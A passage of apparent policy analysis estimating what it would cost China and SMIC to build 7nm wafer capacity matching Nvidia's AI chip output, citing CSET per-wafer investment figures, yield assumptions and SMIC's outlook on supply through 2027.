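China would also have to build the factories. CSET estimated that TSMC invested $14,267 for each 7nm wafer of yearly capacity. At that rate, capacity for 100,000 wafers a month would cost about $17 billion, and capacity for the 186,000 needed to match Nvidia would cost about $32 billion. If SMIC could reach TSMC's 2020 defect density, matching Nvidia would cost $19 billion. SMIC's investment in 2025 came to about $13,800 per wafer of yearly capacity across all its processes, most of them much simpler than 7nm, so its advanced lines probably cost more than TSMC's did.

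These are large sums, but a state could pay them over several years. "If money is no object, then it might happen", the chip industry expert Douglas Fuller told the Financial Times about SMIC's 5nm plans. Wafers are harder to supply than money. At a 20% yield, making a million H100-equivalents a year as 910Cs takes about 10,100 more wafer starts a month than it would at TSMC's defect density. That is as many as all AI chips get under the low capacity estimate. Subsidies can't supply those wafers while SMIC's lines are full, and the company expects the AI chip supply chain to stay tight through 2027 (Pan and Baptista, 2026, *SMIC says AI chip supply chain will remain tight through 2027*).
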